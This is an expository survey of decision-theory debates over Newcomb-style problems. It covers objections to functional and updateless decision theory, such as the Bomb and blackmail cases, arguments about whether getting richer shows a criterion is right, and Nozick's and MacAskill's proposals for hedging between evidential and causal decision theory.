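To see how the numbers work, let D be the amount of money that would be as bad for you to lose as burning to death. The expected losses from each policy are:

| Evaluated | Take Left even if you see a bomb | Take Right if you see a bomb |
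|---|---|---|
| **On the prior** | D ÷ 10²⁴ | about $100 |
| **After you see the bomb** | D | $100 |

On the prior, Left is better if D is less than $10²⁶ (a hundred trillion trillion dollars). Someone who considers burning to death worse than any loss of money could follow FDT and still take Right. But MacAskill could replace the bomb with a lesser harm without changing the structure of the case.

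His objection rests on the principle of Guaranteed Payoffs, which says that if you are certain of the state of the world and of what each act will yield, you should choose the act that yields the most. In Bomb, you know that Left means death and Right means losing $100, so FDT violates the principle by recommending Left. MacAskill thinks any plausible decision theory must satisfy it. One might object that nobody should be completely certain of anything empirical. He replies that you are certain of whatever is part of your evidence, and that a similar principle for near-certainty would work as well.

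Guaranteed Payoffs also forbids paying the driver once you have reached the city, and paying up after losing the coin toss, so several commenters regard it as a restatement of the view they reject. Someone who finds it obvious that you should pay the driver can't consistently use the principle to argue against taking Left. MacAskill can reply that being a person who pays drivers is good, although the act of paying is irrational. He recommends a "global" form of CDT, which assesses acts, characters and rules separately, each by its own effects.

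### Judging by the prior or by what you can see

Demski replies to MacAskill that we should judge a choice by its expected value, using the probabilities that define the problem. Among a trillion trillion people who would take Left, only about one finds a bomb there, and the others save $100. He compares complaining about the unlucky one to calling a bet at excellent odds irrational because it lost. He would accept Guaranteed Payoffs if it were limited to problems with no uncertainty at the outset, which would exclude Bomb because its description includes the predictor's error rate.

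He adds that a decision problem should always specify how agents come to be in it. Suppose there is no predictor, and someone puts a bomb in one box and charges $100 for the other. CDT and EDT treat this as the same choice as Bomb, since the options and their results are the same. FDT treats it as a different problem, and FDT agents pay the $100.

But a person looking at the bomb can ask why the prior should still guide her. Unlike the gambler, she chooses after the outcome is known. She now gives no credence to the possibilities that make Left a good policy, and taking Left will not save her $100 in any of them. MacAskill doesn't find it compelling to judge choices by how well the agent does in possible worlds other than her own.

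*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), a post on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the same point with another case. A predictor that is right 99.9% of the time puts everyone to sleep and wakes you only if it predicts that, thirty years later, you will cut off your own leg for no benefit. Under FDT, you should cut off the leg, since people who would do so are much more likely to be woken. But you have already been awake for thirty years, and cutting off your leg can't make it more likely that you were woken.

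Some defenders of FDT answer that you can't be sure you are the real person, because the predictor's simulation might have the same experiences as you. If you are the simulation, choosing Left could keep the bomb out of the real box. *Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* replies that we can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious. It adds that a self-interested simulation would have no reason to care what happens to the real person.

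A commenter on MacAskill's post who favors UDT takes this second point seriously and distinguishes two readings of Bomb. If the simulated person saw no bomb, what you do on seeing one played no part in the prediction, and UDT also recommends Right. If the simulated person did see a bomb, you may be that person. Someone who cares only about herself could reason that her choice makes no difference to her if she is the simulation, and that Left kills her if she is real, so she should take Right. UDT can't reproduce this reasoning because it assigns utilities to whole histories of the world, which don't mark anyone as "me". The commenter thinks this may not matter for an AI system built without selfish values but could be a real problem for humans.

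### The stalemate over standpoint

Suppose that someone who has seen the bomb can still choose a criterion. By CDT's scoring, she loses $100 if she keeps CDT and D if she adopts FDT. By FDT's scoring, she loses D ÷ 10²⁴ if she keeps FDT and about $100 if she adopts CDT. Each criterion recommends itself, as EDT and CDT did in front of the filled boxes. Here EDT and CDT agree, but they disagree with FDT, which evaluates the options before taking account of what she sees rather than after.

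Demski denies that the positions are symmetrical. EDT and CDT would often choose to replace themselves with something like FDT for later problems, whereas FDT would keep itself. In Bomb, a causal decision theorist who could choose her policy before the simulation would commit to Left if D is below the threshold. An evidential decision theorist would still make that commitment just before looking. Only the policy-level criteria give the same advice at every stage.

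This is an advantage if a criterion ought to endorse itself at every time. But these criteria do so by always ranking policies according to the same prior, and this works equally well for a bad prior. Suppose someone's prior makes her certain that every predictor fills the boxes at random. Two-boxing is the best policy according to that prior, and a policy-level criterion with this prior will keep endorsing itself however many accurate predictions she later reads about. Self-endorsement therefore can't show which prior is right. One of FDT's defenders says only that its followers should expect to do well from the "natural" starting point of a problem, and critics will ask what makes that point natural for someone who has already passed it.

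Meacham considers the complaint that people should do what is reasonable by their current credences, not their initial ones. If "reasonable" means whatever maximizes expected utility on current credences, he says, the complaint assumes that standard decision theory is right. If it means whatever cohesive decision theory prescribes, someone who follows that theory is already doing what is reasonable. He thinks his theory is justified to the extent that it gives intuitively correct advice, so Bomb is relevant evidence. Many people find that the case counts heavily against taking Left.

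### Schwarz's objections

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz describes a person who can keep a ruinous secret quiet by paying a blackmailer $1, once. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay and rarely threatens anyone who won't. Under FDT, the victim should refuse, because people who would refuse are seldom blackmailed. Schwarz calls this advice insane, since the victim is already being blackmailed and can't choose not to be. He also concedes that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

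Another of his cases relies on the fact that FDT's recommendations depend on what would follow if FDT itself recommended something different, not just if this agent had a different disposition. A man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he might well not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. FDT therefore recommends that he have children.

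A commenter argued that the case is inconsistent, because each generation's decision depends on the one before it, without end. Schwarz answered that he had supposed only that the father probably reasoned in the same way, so nothing impossible follows. In Newcomb's problem, FDT agents can at least say that they usually find full boxes, but Schwarz sees no meaningful statistical sense in which they do better in the father's case.

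He also asks why FDT needs suppositions about mathematics. An agent could instead suppose that she is the kind of person who takes one box, which is an ordinary possibility even if she takes two. Under FDT, she has to suppose that a function has an output it doesn't have, which is as impossible as 6288 + 1048 having a different sum. In a mathematical proof by contradiction, anything follows from an impossible assumption. If the same were true here, supposing that FDT recommends two-boxing would imply both that the opaque box is empty and that it contains a million dollars.

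Schwarz adds that credences revised in this way may violate the laws of probability, because the agent would have to remain certain of basic arithmetic while accepting something that arithmetic rules out. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no satisfactory account of such suppositions and call this FDT's main drawback compared with CDT. They regard the difficulty as technical, since mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow from a conjecture that may turn out to be necessarily false.

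### Whether FDT gives definite advice

Even with such an account, FDT would need a way to tell when two systems compute the same function. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. It computes a different function if its minus sign means what ours does, but the same function if people there use the sign for positive numbers. He concludes that physical facts don't determine which function a system computes, so whether FDT recommends one-boxing depends on an arbitrary interpretation of the predictor. A commenter replied that we can choose the interpretation that matters for the payoffs. A simulation that answers in French still corresponds to you in the relevant way, because the predictor fills the box according to what the French words mean.

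Many predictors don't simulate anyone. MacAskill supposes that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two, and that a predictor bases its predictions only on nationality. FDT then seems to recommend two-boxing. Several of its defenders accept this, since your choice doesn't affect your nationality. MacAskill thinks they then give up much of the motivation for FDT, because the appeal of one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor works.

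*Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* sharpens this objection with two predictors that always agree. One checks for a gene that is 99.9% correlated with two-boxing, and the other runs a simulation that is 99.9% accurate and errs in the same cases. Each puts $3,000 in the opaque box if it expects one-boxing, and the other box holds $1,000. FDT recommends two-boxing with the first predictor and one-boxing with the second. Yet if both sent in forecasts and the first to arrive determined the contents, the order of arrival would make no difference. The post concludes that your choice shouldn't depend on the predictor's method.

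EDT satisfies this principle by recommending one box in both cases, and CDT satisfies it by recommending two. A defender of FDT can reply that although the forecasts always agree, they would differ if the agent's decision function had a different output, since her genes would stay the same. This reply depends on an account of what would happen if the function had a different output, and FDT has no such account.

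The post also considers replacing that account with ordinary conditional credences, so that an agent asks what she would expect if she learned that her decision function yields one-boxing. This gives definite answers, but they are the same as those of an updateless form of EDT. An agent who learned that her function yields smoking would become more confident that she has the lesion, so the theory would advise her not to smoke, contrary to what Yudkowsky and Soares want. FDT therefore needs a relation stronger than correlation and weaker than causation, and the post expresses doubt that one exists.

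Demski agrees that the problem is serious, and says he would consider it damning if some other approach could avoid it. He points out that CDT also takes its causal diagram as given. He had also argued that causal suppositions must be mathematical because physics is mathematics, but he withdrew this argument after a commenter objected that physical systems have their own well-defined causal suppositions.

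UDT avoids impossible suppositions when a problem is given as a complete decision tree that specifies how the prediction varies with the policy. Bomb can be drawn as such a tree, so the dispute over the prior arises even if we know exactly what depends on what. If a predictor bases its predictions on nationality, someone must still decide whether the prediction should vary with the policy in the tree.

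## Whether getting richer shows that a criterion is right

In arguments about self-endorsement and cases such as Bomb, each side tends to end up relying on what it already found obvious. Many people think counting the money is a simpler test. People who take one box in Newcomb's problem usually leave with a million dollars, while those who take both usually leave with a thousand. One-boxers therefore ask two-boxers, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?"

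### The argument in premises

Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, takes his statement of the argument from Ahmed and Price. It runs roughly as follows:

1. In Newcomb problems, one-boxing brings in more money on average than two-boxing.
2. Everyone can see that this is so.
3. One-boxing therefore foreseeably does better than two-boxing.
4. CDT therefore commits its followers to the foreseeably worse option.

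Ahmed and Price conclude that if everyone knows which strategy does better on average, it is rational to follow that strategy, even if CDT forbids it.

With a predictor that is right 90% of the time, one-boxers average $900,000 and two-boxers $101,000. Wells points out that these averages are the evidential expected values of the two acts. If one of the argument's premises is that rational people maximize evidential expected value, that premise is EDT, and a causalist can reject it at once.

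He therefore restates it as an inference to the best explanation. Followers of EDT end up richer in Newcomb's problem than followers of CDT, and the best explanation is that EDT gives rational advice and CDT doesn't. This version does not presuppose EDT, but it fails if something else better explains the difference in wealth.

### Riches reserved for the irrational

Gibbard and Harper (1978) gave another explanation, which is that if someone predicts behaviour very well and gives large rewards to people he expects to act irrationally, irrational people will get rich. Lewis (1981), in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, agreed and added that two-boxers never had the chance to get rich, because the opaque box was already empty when they chose. He preferred to say that the predictor "pre-rewards" irrationality, because taking one box doesn't cause the money to be there.

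Lewis then asked whether one-boxers had to accept this explanation too. Perhaps everyone should agree that a good enough predictor could enrich irrational people, whatever rationality turns out to be. He concluded, with regret, that one-boxers could consistently refuse. To show why, he imagined that the predictor changes sides. It now announces that it will leave a million only for people it expects to make whichever choice EDT counts as irrational. There are three possibilities:

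- If EDT rules out one-boxing, one-boxers will almost certainly find the million and two-boxers won't. But then EDT recommends one-boxing.
- If EDT rules out two-boxing, two-boxers will almost certainly find the million. But then EDT recommends two-boxing.
- If EDT permits both, the predictor never leaves a million. But then two-boxing is $1,000 better, so EDT doesn't permit both.

All three are contradictory, so no predictor could carry out this policy. Once an evidentialist expects a choice to come with riches, EDT recommends that choice. She can be unlucky, but she can't know beforehand that people who choose irrationally by her standard will get rich. A causalist facing the two boxes does know that people who choose irrationally by the causalist standard will get rich. Lewis called the result a standoff, in which two-boxers may go on thinking that one-boxers' wealth proves nothing, and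 one-boxers may go on thinking that it proves them right.

Some people suggested to him that the reversed policy is possible, because a woman certain that she will do what EDT recommends could infer that there is no million for her, and so take both boxes. He answered that someone already certain what she will do is no longer deliberating. In *Poor one-boxers*, Schwarz describes a story that he thinks comes close to the reversed set-up. In one version, you belong to an endless line of copies of yourself. Each copy receives either $100 or $1,000 before facing a Newcomb problem, and the amount depends on whether the previous copy took both boxes.

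### What the predictor rewards

In *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, Yudkowsky imagines a two-boxer who protests that it isn't her fault if the predictor rewards only people with irrational dispositions. He and Soares reject this excuse because the predictor, unlike the superintelligence in the Alphabetical Box case, responds only to the choice it foresees, not to the reasoning behind it.

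*Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* gives a clearer example of a reward for irrationality, in which a demon scans your brain and tortures you if you are more than minimally rational. You would be better off irrational, and no theory of choice could help you by recommending a different act. But in Newcomb's problem, a theory can help its followers by recommending one box.

In *Success-First Decision Theories*, Greene (2018) agrees that the predictor doesn't reward irrationality as such. He reads Gibbard, Harper and Lewis as claiming only that it rewards people for a predicted choice, and that this choice is irrational. He thinks two-boxers should admit that rational people do worse in this problem, without softening the admission by blaming the predictor.

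This answers the complaint that the predictor is biased against a way of thinking, but not Lewis's other point, that the million was not available to the two-boxer when she chose.

### Whether two-boxers had the same opportunities

Schwarz imagines a dinner at which known supporters of CDT choose from a five-star menu, while supporters of EDT choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The CDT supporters eat better, but this is no evidence for CDT. He concludes that comparing people's results is informative only if they all face the same choice.

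Wells develops this into a general account of when wealth indicates rationality. His Bluecomb case has the usual boxes and prizes, but the opaque box contains the million if an observer judged yesterday that you have blue eyes. Blue, who has blue eyes, takes one box every month and usually gets $1,000,000. Green, who has green eyes, takes both and usually gets $1,000. Blue is much richer but leaves $1,000 behind each time for no reason. Under EDT, too, Blue and Green should each take both boxes, because they know their own eye colour and their choices are no further evidence about it.

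Suppose Newcomb's predictor relies on a brain scan and expects one-boxing if the scan shows a certain neural property. One-boxers tend to have the property and two-boxers tend to lack it. According to Wells, one-boxers are richer for the same reason Blue is, which is that the predictor more often gives them a chance at the million.

An evidentialist will point out that Blue and Green know their eye colour, whereas nobody who faces Newcomb's problem knows what the scan showed. In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow has a one-boxer, Erica, make this reply to a two-boxer, Chloe. Erica says that two people make the same choice only if they have the same options, evidence, probabilities and desires. She can therefore dismiss the comparison with a man who saw $1,000,000 in a transparent box, took only that box, and ended up richer than she did when she saw that her box was empty. He and Erica had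 different evidence, but she and Chloe had the same evidence in Newcomb's problem.

Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, challenges the claim that two-boxers lack the opportunity to get the million. He adapts Harry Frankfurt's examples from the free will debate, in which a controller intervenes only if he detects that someone is about to do the wrong thing. In Ahmed's version, Jones can press button O, which pays $1,000, or button M, which pays nothing. A chip in his brain detects a pattern that always precedes a decision to press M but sometimes occurs without one. If the pattern occurs, the controller reprograms the machine so that either button pays an extra $1,000,000. Pressing M corresponds to taking one box and pressing O to taking both.

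Jones presses O and gets only $1,000. Ahmed argues that Jones had an opportunity to press M, because nobody would have stopped him, but no opportunity to press M without getting the million, because the controller had ruled that out. Ahmed concludes that Jones had an opportunity to get the million. The argument works only if a controller who never has to intervene can still remove opportunities, as defenders of Frankfurt's examples usually claim.

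A causalist could object that Jones had no opportunity to press M either, since his brain lacked the pattern. But then Jones could not have chosen differently, so it would be odd for the causalist to praise him for choosing rationally.

### A fair coin toss that evidentialists lose

Wells thinks wealth is sometimes relevant. If everyone has an equal opportunity to do well, people who do better on average probably choose better. He therefore looked for a case with equal opportunities in which EDT and CDT disagree. He couldn't use the case where evidentialists pay not to look into the opaque box, because they still end up richer than causalists after paying.

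In his new case, Newcomb Coin Toss, someone tosses a fair coin and puts a $6,000 check in a box if it lands heads or a $4,000 invoice if it lands tails. You must take the box, either for free or for $3,000. Before you choose, a predictor forecasts whether you will pay the $3,000 and sets a light as follows:

| | Predictor expects you to pay | Predictor expects you to take it for free |
|---|---|---|
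| **Box holds the check** | On or off, by a coin toss | On |
| **Box holds the invoice** | Off | On or off, by a coin toss |

You can look at the light for nothing, or pay a fee of $2,000 to choose without looking. If the predictor is perfect, EDT gives these values after you look:

| Light | Pay $3,000 for the box | Take it for free |
|---|---|---|
| **On** | $3,000 | $2,667 |
| **Off** | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |

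EDT recommends paying the $3,000 whether the light is on or off. When the light is on, for instance, paying proves that the box holds the check, because the light is never on when the predictor expects you to pay and the box holds the invoice. Taking the box for free leaves a one-third chance of the invoice.

Before looking, an evidentialist values taking the box for free at $1,000 and paying for it at −$2,000. She knows that she will pay if she looks, so she gives up $2,000 to avoid seeing the light and then takes the box for free. She loses $1,000 on average. A causalist looks, takes the box for free, and gains $1,000 on average. Both find the check half the time, since the coin toss settles the contents before the predictor acts. Wells sees no way for evidentialists to blame their losses on unequal opportunities, and rejects EDT.

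Ahmed replied in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* (2020) that Wells has not described any single decision problem in which evidentialists have the same opportunities as causalists and end up poorer. He finds four possible problems in Wells's example and argues that evidentialists do at least as well as causalists in each. He also offers his own case, in which causalists have the same opportunities as evidentialists and do worse.

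The central complaint, as Weatherson explains it, is that the two women are in different situations when they decide whether to pay the fee, because they have different evidence about what they will do later. One expects to follow EDT after seeing the light, and the other expects to follow CDT. A causalist who expected to become an evidentialist before the second choice would pay the fee too.

However, Weatherson thinks this reply would also defeat the original argument from riches. In Newcomb's problem, a two-boxer expects the opaque box to be empty and a one-boxer expects it to be full. If it is unfair to compare people who have different expectations about their own conduct, one-boxers can't appeal to their millions. An evidentialist could answer that in Newcomb's problem the two people may have the same expectations until they start deliberating, whereas in Wells's case their expectations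 differ before the first choice.

### A case with the same expectations

To avoid this dispute, Weatherson devised a game in which every player has the same expectations at the point where the theories disagree. A fair coin lands, and only the player sees it. She announces "Up" or "Down", and a demon then guesses how the coin landed. The demon has already predicted, almost perfectly, what she would announce after heads and after tails. He guesses at random if he expected the same announcement in both cases, or if her announcement surprises him. The player's payoffs are:

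| Coin and announcement | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads, "Up"** | 40 | 400 |
| **Heads, "Down"** | 0 | 0 |
| **Tails, "Up"** | 40 | 28 |
| **Tails, "Down"** | 0 | 44 |

After heads, everyone announces "Up". After tails, an evidentialist reasons that if she announces "Down", the demon has probably foreseen it, so he will work out that the coin landed tails and she will get 44. If she announces "Up", he has probably foreseen that too and will guess at random, so she can expect 34. She therefore announces "Down" and, over many games, averages (40 + 44) ÷ 2 = 42.

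Causalists disagree about this choice. On the version of CDT that Gallow defends, you should announce "Up", because "Up" gets you 12 more than "Down" if the demon expected "Up", while "Down" gets you only 4 more than "Up" if he expected "Down". Someone who follows this theory announces "Up" every time, so the demon always guesses at random, and she averages (40 + 400 + 40 + 28) ÷ 4 = 127.

But if the 400 were any number below 60, the evidentialist would come out ahead instead. That number is a payoff after heads, where the two theories agree, and it has no bearing on what to do after tails, where they differ. Weatherson concludes that comparing riches shows which theory would have been best to adopt at the start. EDT and CDT are supposed to evaluate a choice by what can still follow from it, so he thinks evidentialists can't coherently rely on such comparisons. He leaves open whether supporters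 of theories like FDT can.

### Testing theories by their success

Greene thinks we should ask which theory it would be best to adopt. He compares a decision theorist to a pharmacist testing medicines. The theories are the treatments, and their followers' success is the result. He takes the idea from the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied a game in which two people in separate rooms choose "heads" or "tails" and win a prize if they both say the same word. Standard game theory offers no reason to prefer either word, and random answers match half the time. But a large majority of people say "heads", so they match much more often. Schelling thought that working best is enough to make a rule rational.

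Whether one-boxers or two-boxers get richer in an experiment depends on what the experimenter varies. If she varies people's acts and holds fixed everything the acts don't cause, two-boxers get $1,000 more. If she varies the theories people follow and lets the predictor examine each person, followers of a one-boxing theory usually get $1 million and followers of a two-boxing theory usually get $1,000. Greene therefore thinks one can favour one-boxing while caring only about causes. He prefers to vary theories because, once people's abilities, beliefs and luck are equal, it would be strange if being rational were itself a handicap.

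Greene argues that EDT's success in the original problem does not generalize. When both boxes are transparent, evidentialists take both and tend to end up as poor as causalists. In a world full of such problems, someone with a one-boxing rule could ask evidentialists and causalists alike why they aren't rich. Greene looks for a "success-first" theory that earns the million in both versions.

He adds controls to keep the experiments fair. The subjects' credences must match the real chances, and they must have unlimited time and ability to think. The rewards must not depend on which theory a subject follows, only on what she does or what someone predicts she will do. Without the last control, an experiment could be like a flu trial in which the treatment loses to a placebo because someone poisoned every patient who received it.

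These controls also stop a success-first theory from treating every correlation as an effect. In the Smoking Lesion problem, neither a person's choice nor her theory affects whether she has the lesion, so if she follows a theory that rules out smoking, she only loses the pleasure of smoking.

Greene doesn't think any existing theory fully succeeds. Edward McClennen's "resolute chooser" sticks to plans she has made, but she takes both boxes if she learns about the predictor too late to make a plan. In the causal version of Meacham's cohesive decision theory, the right choice depends on the agent's initial credence that the prediction is still to come, and it's hard to say what someone with no evidence should believe about the date. Greene suggests that functional decision theory may solve this problem.

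A causalist can object to the choice of experiment. Greene says that if the predictor acted before the agent was born, the experiment tests only whatever produced the agent, and no longer tests the agent's decision theory. But the causalist is asking what to do once the prediction has been made, and she thinks the same problem arises in the ordinary Newcomb case, where the prediction also comes before the choice. Measuring the effects of a theory someone could have adopted earlier doesn't answer her question.

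The results also depend on which problems people face. Newcomb's Revenge favours people who would take both boxes in the original problem. Greene's controls don't exclude it, because its demon responds to a predicted choice and not to a theory. Greene suspects that no theory does best in every suitable experiment, and he judges theories relative to the experiments under study.

In his dissertation, *Rationality and Success*, Greene (2013) predicted that, given enough time and a varied enough environment, people would come to adopt the norms that reliably bring success, because other norms have unpleasant results. He may be right, but if dinners like Schwarz's were common enough, the same pressure would spread CDT. Greene's own controls, however, rule out using such dinners to test a theory.

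### Two measures for the same payoffs

Everyone in this dispute wants a fair comparison between people, but they disagree about what it has to hold fixed. Wells, for example, counts anything a person's acts cannot causally affect as part of her circumstances, so the contents of the opaque box are part of the two-boxer's bad luck. An evidentialist would hold fixed only what a person's choice is no evidence about, which excludes the contents of the box.

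Gallow shows how hard it is for the two sides to agree on a test. Chloe first suggests giving one-boxers and two-boxers full boxes equally often and seeing who does better. Erica objects that this would make the predictor unreliable. If a one-boxer got the boxes that a two-boxer usually faces, most would be empty, so the predictor would usually be wrong about her, and the test would compare her with someone it can predict reliably.

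Chloe then lets each person keep the boxes she would actually face and changes what she measures. She counts how much each choice added to what the person would otherwise have had. With a 90% accurate predictor, the original payoffs give these averages:

| | Money they leave with | Money the other choice would have brought, given the same boxes | Money their choice added |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One-boxers** | $900,000 | $901,000 | −$1,000 |
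| **Two-boxers** | $101,000 | $100,000 | $1,000 |

Whether one-boxers do better than two-boxers depends on what we count. They leave with $799,000 more, but their choices added $2,000 less. Chloe compares Erica to an heir, who may be rich without having invested wisely. Erica credits her choice with the million because it was evidence that the million was there. Chloe answers that the predictor might as well have paid the million into Erica's bank account the day before, in which case refusing the $1,000 would plainly have added nothing to her fortune.

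Chloe's measure also has a drawback. In another game, envelope Y holds $20, and envelope X holds $100 if the predictor expected you to take Y and nothing otherwise. The predictor is again right 90% of the time. If you take X, you average $10, which is $10 less than you would have got from Y. If you take Y, you get $20, but X would have given you $90 on average, so you miss out on $70. Chloe therefore takes X because she misses out on less that way, even though people who take X leave with half as much on average as people who take Y. At the end of the conversation, neither has persuaded the other.

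A similar disagreement separates EDT from the policy-level criteria. Suppose the boxes are transparent and the predictor is right 99% of the time. Among people who see the million, those who take both boxes leave with $1,001,000 and those who take one leave with $1,000,000. Among everyone the predictor examines, those who would take one box whatever they saw get $990,000 on average, and those who would always take both get $11,000. An evidentialist considers the first comparison the relevant one because it is between people with the same evidence, while a proponent of UDT or FDT considers the second relevant.

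In each case, deciding whom to compare and what to hold fixed amounts to deciding which theory's expected value to use, and the theory that maximizes that value will come out ahead. A weaker measure, such as avoiding certain losses, does little to settle the dispute. In Ahmed's case about the past and the laws of nature, CDT requires you to accept a bet that you are certain to lose, but a causalist can still say that it leaves you $9 better off than the alternative would have.

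### Whether there is a fact to find

Some people conclude that no fact settles which decision theory is best. The LessWrong post *Decision Theory Anti-realism* argues that "better" has several meanings here and that the theories win under different ones. It lists eight, including these:

| What "better" could mean | Which theory wins in Newcomb's problem |
|---|---|
| **A miracle overrides your nature at the moment of choice, and you do better by choosing as the theory recommends** | CDT |
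| **People who in fact choose as the theory recommends do better** | EDT |
| **People who adopt and apply the theory do better** | Depends on what the predictor responds to |
| **Programmers who build machines to choose that way get more successful machines** | Depends on what the predictor responds to |

The post illustrates the first reading with a joke theory, "Floating Decision Theory", under which someone falling past the fifth floor of the Empire State Building should float gently to the ground. That would be an excellent outcome, but it isn't an option. The post suggests that Newcomb's problem has a similar flaw, since we have to treat a choice as free while assuming that the predictor already knows what it will be. It also argues that once we say exactly what we want from a decision theory, there is nothing left to dispute, and choosing one would be like choosing a programming language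 for a particular job.

One commenter compared decision theory to the study of materials before modern chemistry. Metalworkers, cooks and alchemists each had concepts that suited their purposes, and it might have seemed that no single account was best. Chemistry provided one that was far more accurate and useful than any of theirs. The commenter expects similar progress in decision theory. Another replied that the comparison works only if the aim is to build useful agents, whereas much of the debate is about what people have reason to do.

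Without a neutral measure of success, success cannot be the only ground for choosing a theory, because we first have to decide what counts as success. There may still be a fact about which theory is right, and people can still argue for principles directly, as MacAskill does for Guaranteed Payoffs and Spencer does for his principle about preferring decisions that guarantee more. They can ask what a principle implies in cases it wasn't designed for, what else someone who rejects it has to give up, and whether it still seems true after reflection.

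We already argue this way in ethics, where there is no measure of good outcomes common to all moral theories. Scientific reasoning depends on such principles too. Most people think that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true, other things being equal. The past success of simple hypotheses can't establish this without circularity. The hypothesis that simplicity was a good guide until today and will now stop being one fits the same record, and we usually dismiss it because it is more complicated.

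## Compromises between the criteria and attempts to remove the conflict

Since evidentialists and causalists can't agree on a measure of success, some philosophers have stopped trying to choose between the two criteria. Some let both count towards the same decision. Others argue that EDT and CDT, properly understood, recommend the same act.

### Adding the two values together

In *Decisions of Principle, Principles of Decision*, a 1991 lecture, Nozick returned to Newcomb's problem and pointed out that people had paid little attention to the $1,000. If the dominance argument is right, you should take both boxes even if the $1,000 is cut to $1. If the evidential argument is right and the predictor is 99% accurate, you should take one box even if the $1,000 is raised to $900,000. Nozick thought that few two-boxers would be comfortable with the first result and few one-boxers with the second.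 He inferred that nobody has complete confidence in the argument they follow in the original problem.

He proposed giving each act a "decision-value":

DV(A) = Wc × U(A) + We × V(A)

Under this compromise, a person chooses an act with the highest weighted total, Wc × U + We × V, where U and V are the act's values under CDT and EDT, and Wc and We are the weights the person gives to the two theories.

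To see how this works, let X be the smaller prize and let the weights add up to 1. CDT favours two-boxing by X, and EDT favours one-boxing by $980,000 − X. The total therefore favours one-boxing when

We × (980,000 − X) > Wc × X

which simplifies to X < We × 980,000. The table gives the results for two people with different weights.

| Weight on EDT | Amount at which the choice flips | Smaller prize $1 | Smaller prize $1,000 | Smaller prize $900,000 |
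|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.8** | $784,000 | One box | One box | Both |
| **0.0005** | $490 | One box | Both | Both |

Both people change their minds as Nozick expected, but the second gives EDT hardly any weight. With the usual prizes, anyone who gives EDT more than 1/980 of the total weight takes one box. Nozick thought that people disagree about Newcomb's problem because they weight the criteria differently. If utility equals dollars, every two-boxer must then give EDT about a thousandth of the weight or less. Nozick left open whether the weights might vary with the kind of decision. If they did, a two-boxer could give EDT more weight in other decisions, but the formula would be much less informative.

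Nozick held that both theories capture legitimate reasons and that the weights measure the force of each, rather than being just a way of coping with uncertainty. In 1969 he had thought it absurd to choose a career because of what the choice indicated about your genes, but under the new formula such evidence always counts for something. He had no theory of how large the weights should be, and said he would welcome one. The proposal leaves Newcomb's problem unchanged, but people who accept the formula now have to argue about the weights.

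### Uncertainty about which theory is right

The weights can also represent how confident you are that each theory is correct. MacAskill (2016), in *Smokers, psychos, and decision-theoretic uncertainty*, calls the general idea "metanormativism". In his version, you multiply an option's value under each theory by your credence in that theory, then add the results. The arithmetic is the same as Nozick's, but a weight of 0.1 on EDT now means you are 10% confident that EDT is right.

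*The Evidentialist's Wager* (MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, 2021) supports this kind of hedging with two variations on Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor. In the first, the transparent box contains $980,000. EDT is indifferent, since it values either choice at $990,000, while CDT favours two-boxing by $980,000. In the second, the transparent box is empty, so CDT is indifferent and EDT favours one-boxing by $980,000. It seems clear that you should take both boxes in the first case and only one in the second. Neither theory requires both choices, but someone with some confidence in each theory has a reason to make them.

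In another of their examples, ten lives depend on what is in the opaque box, and for $5 you can read a book from the distant future that proves which decision theory is correct. EDT recommends one-boxing immediately and CDT recommends two-boxing immediately, so by either theory the book is a waste of $5. Yet it seems reckless not to buy it. If so, there must be some sense in which what you ought to do depends on your uncertainty about which theory is correct.

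They also report a study in which people were more likely to take one box when more was at stake under EDT than under CDT. This suggests that people's intuitions depend on the stakes, as Nozick guessed, though people could be wrong to hedge.

### The evidentialist's wager

Hedging requires a common scale for the two theories. MacAskill and colleagues argue that such a scale is easy to provide, because EDT and CDT disagree only about which probabilities to use. A person can use the same values for outcomes in both calculations.

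In their main example, the transparent box holds one dose of a cure for a fatal disease. The opaque box holds ten doses if the predictor expected one-boxing, and none otherwise. With a 99% accurate predictor, EDT favours one-boxing by 9.9 − 1.1 = 8.8 lives, while CDT favours two-boxing by one life. Someone who is only 1% confident in EDT should take both boxes, since 0.01 × 8.8 is less than 0.99 × 1. One-boxing would be the better choice only if the stakes under EDT were more than 11.25 times as large.

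MacAskill and colleagues argue that the stakes are probably higher under EDT than under CDT for an altruist. The universe may contain a huge number of people who reason much as you do and face similar choices. If you take one box, that is evidence that they will too, and an altruist cares about the lives they save. These people raise the stakes under EDT but not under CDT, because your choice has no effect on them. If your one-boxing raises the probability that each of them will one-box by just one percentage point, about 1,025 of them are enough. By one estimate they cite, 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth in the future. They conclude that an altruist should usually act as EDT recommends, even if she thinks CDT is much more likely to be correct. The same argument favours functional decision theory over CDT.

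Correlations can also reduce the stakes. Suppose your evil twin, whose choice always matches yours, faces the same problem with prizes half as large and gives his winnings to a cause that undoes your good work. In MacAskill and colleagues' example, CDT favours two-boxing by $10,000 with or without the twin, but the twin reduces EDT's margin for one-boxing from $9,600 to $4,800. They think such cases are rare. If most people whose choices were linked to yours tended to do the opposite of what you did, EDT itself would recommend two-boxing, and EDT's stakes would still decide the matter.

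In an infinite universe, the stakes under EDT grow without limit as you consider larger regions around you, so any credence in EDT above zero is enough for the wager. MacAskill and colleagues concede that this way of comparing infinite worlds conflicts with the very plausible principle that one world is at least as good as another if the same people exist in both and nobody is worse off in the first. The result is also awkward for hedging itself, because a theory you consider almost certainly false could determine nearly everything you do.

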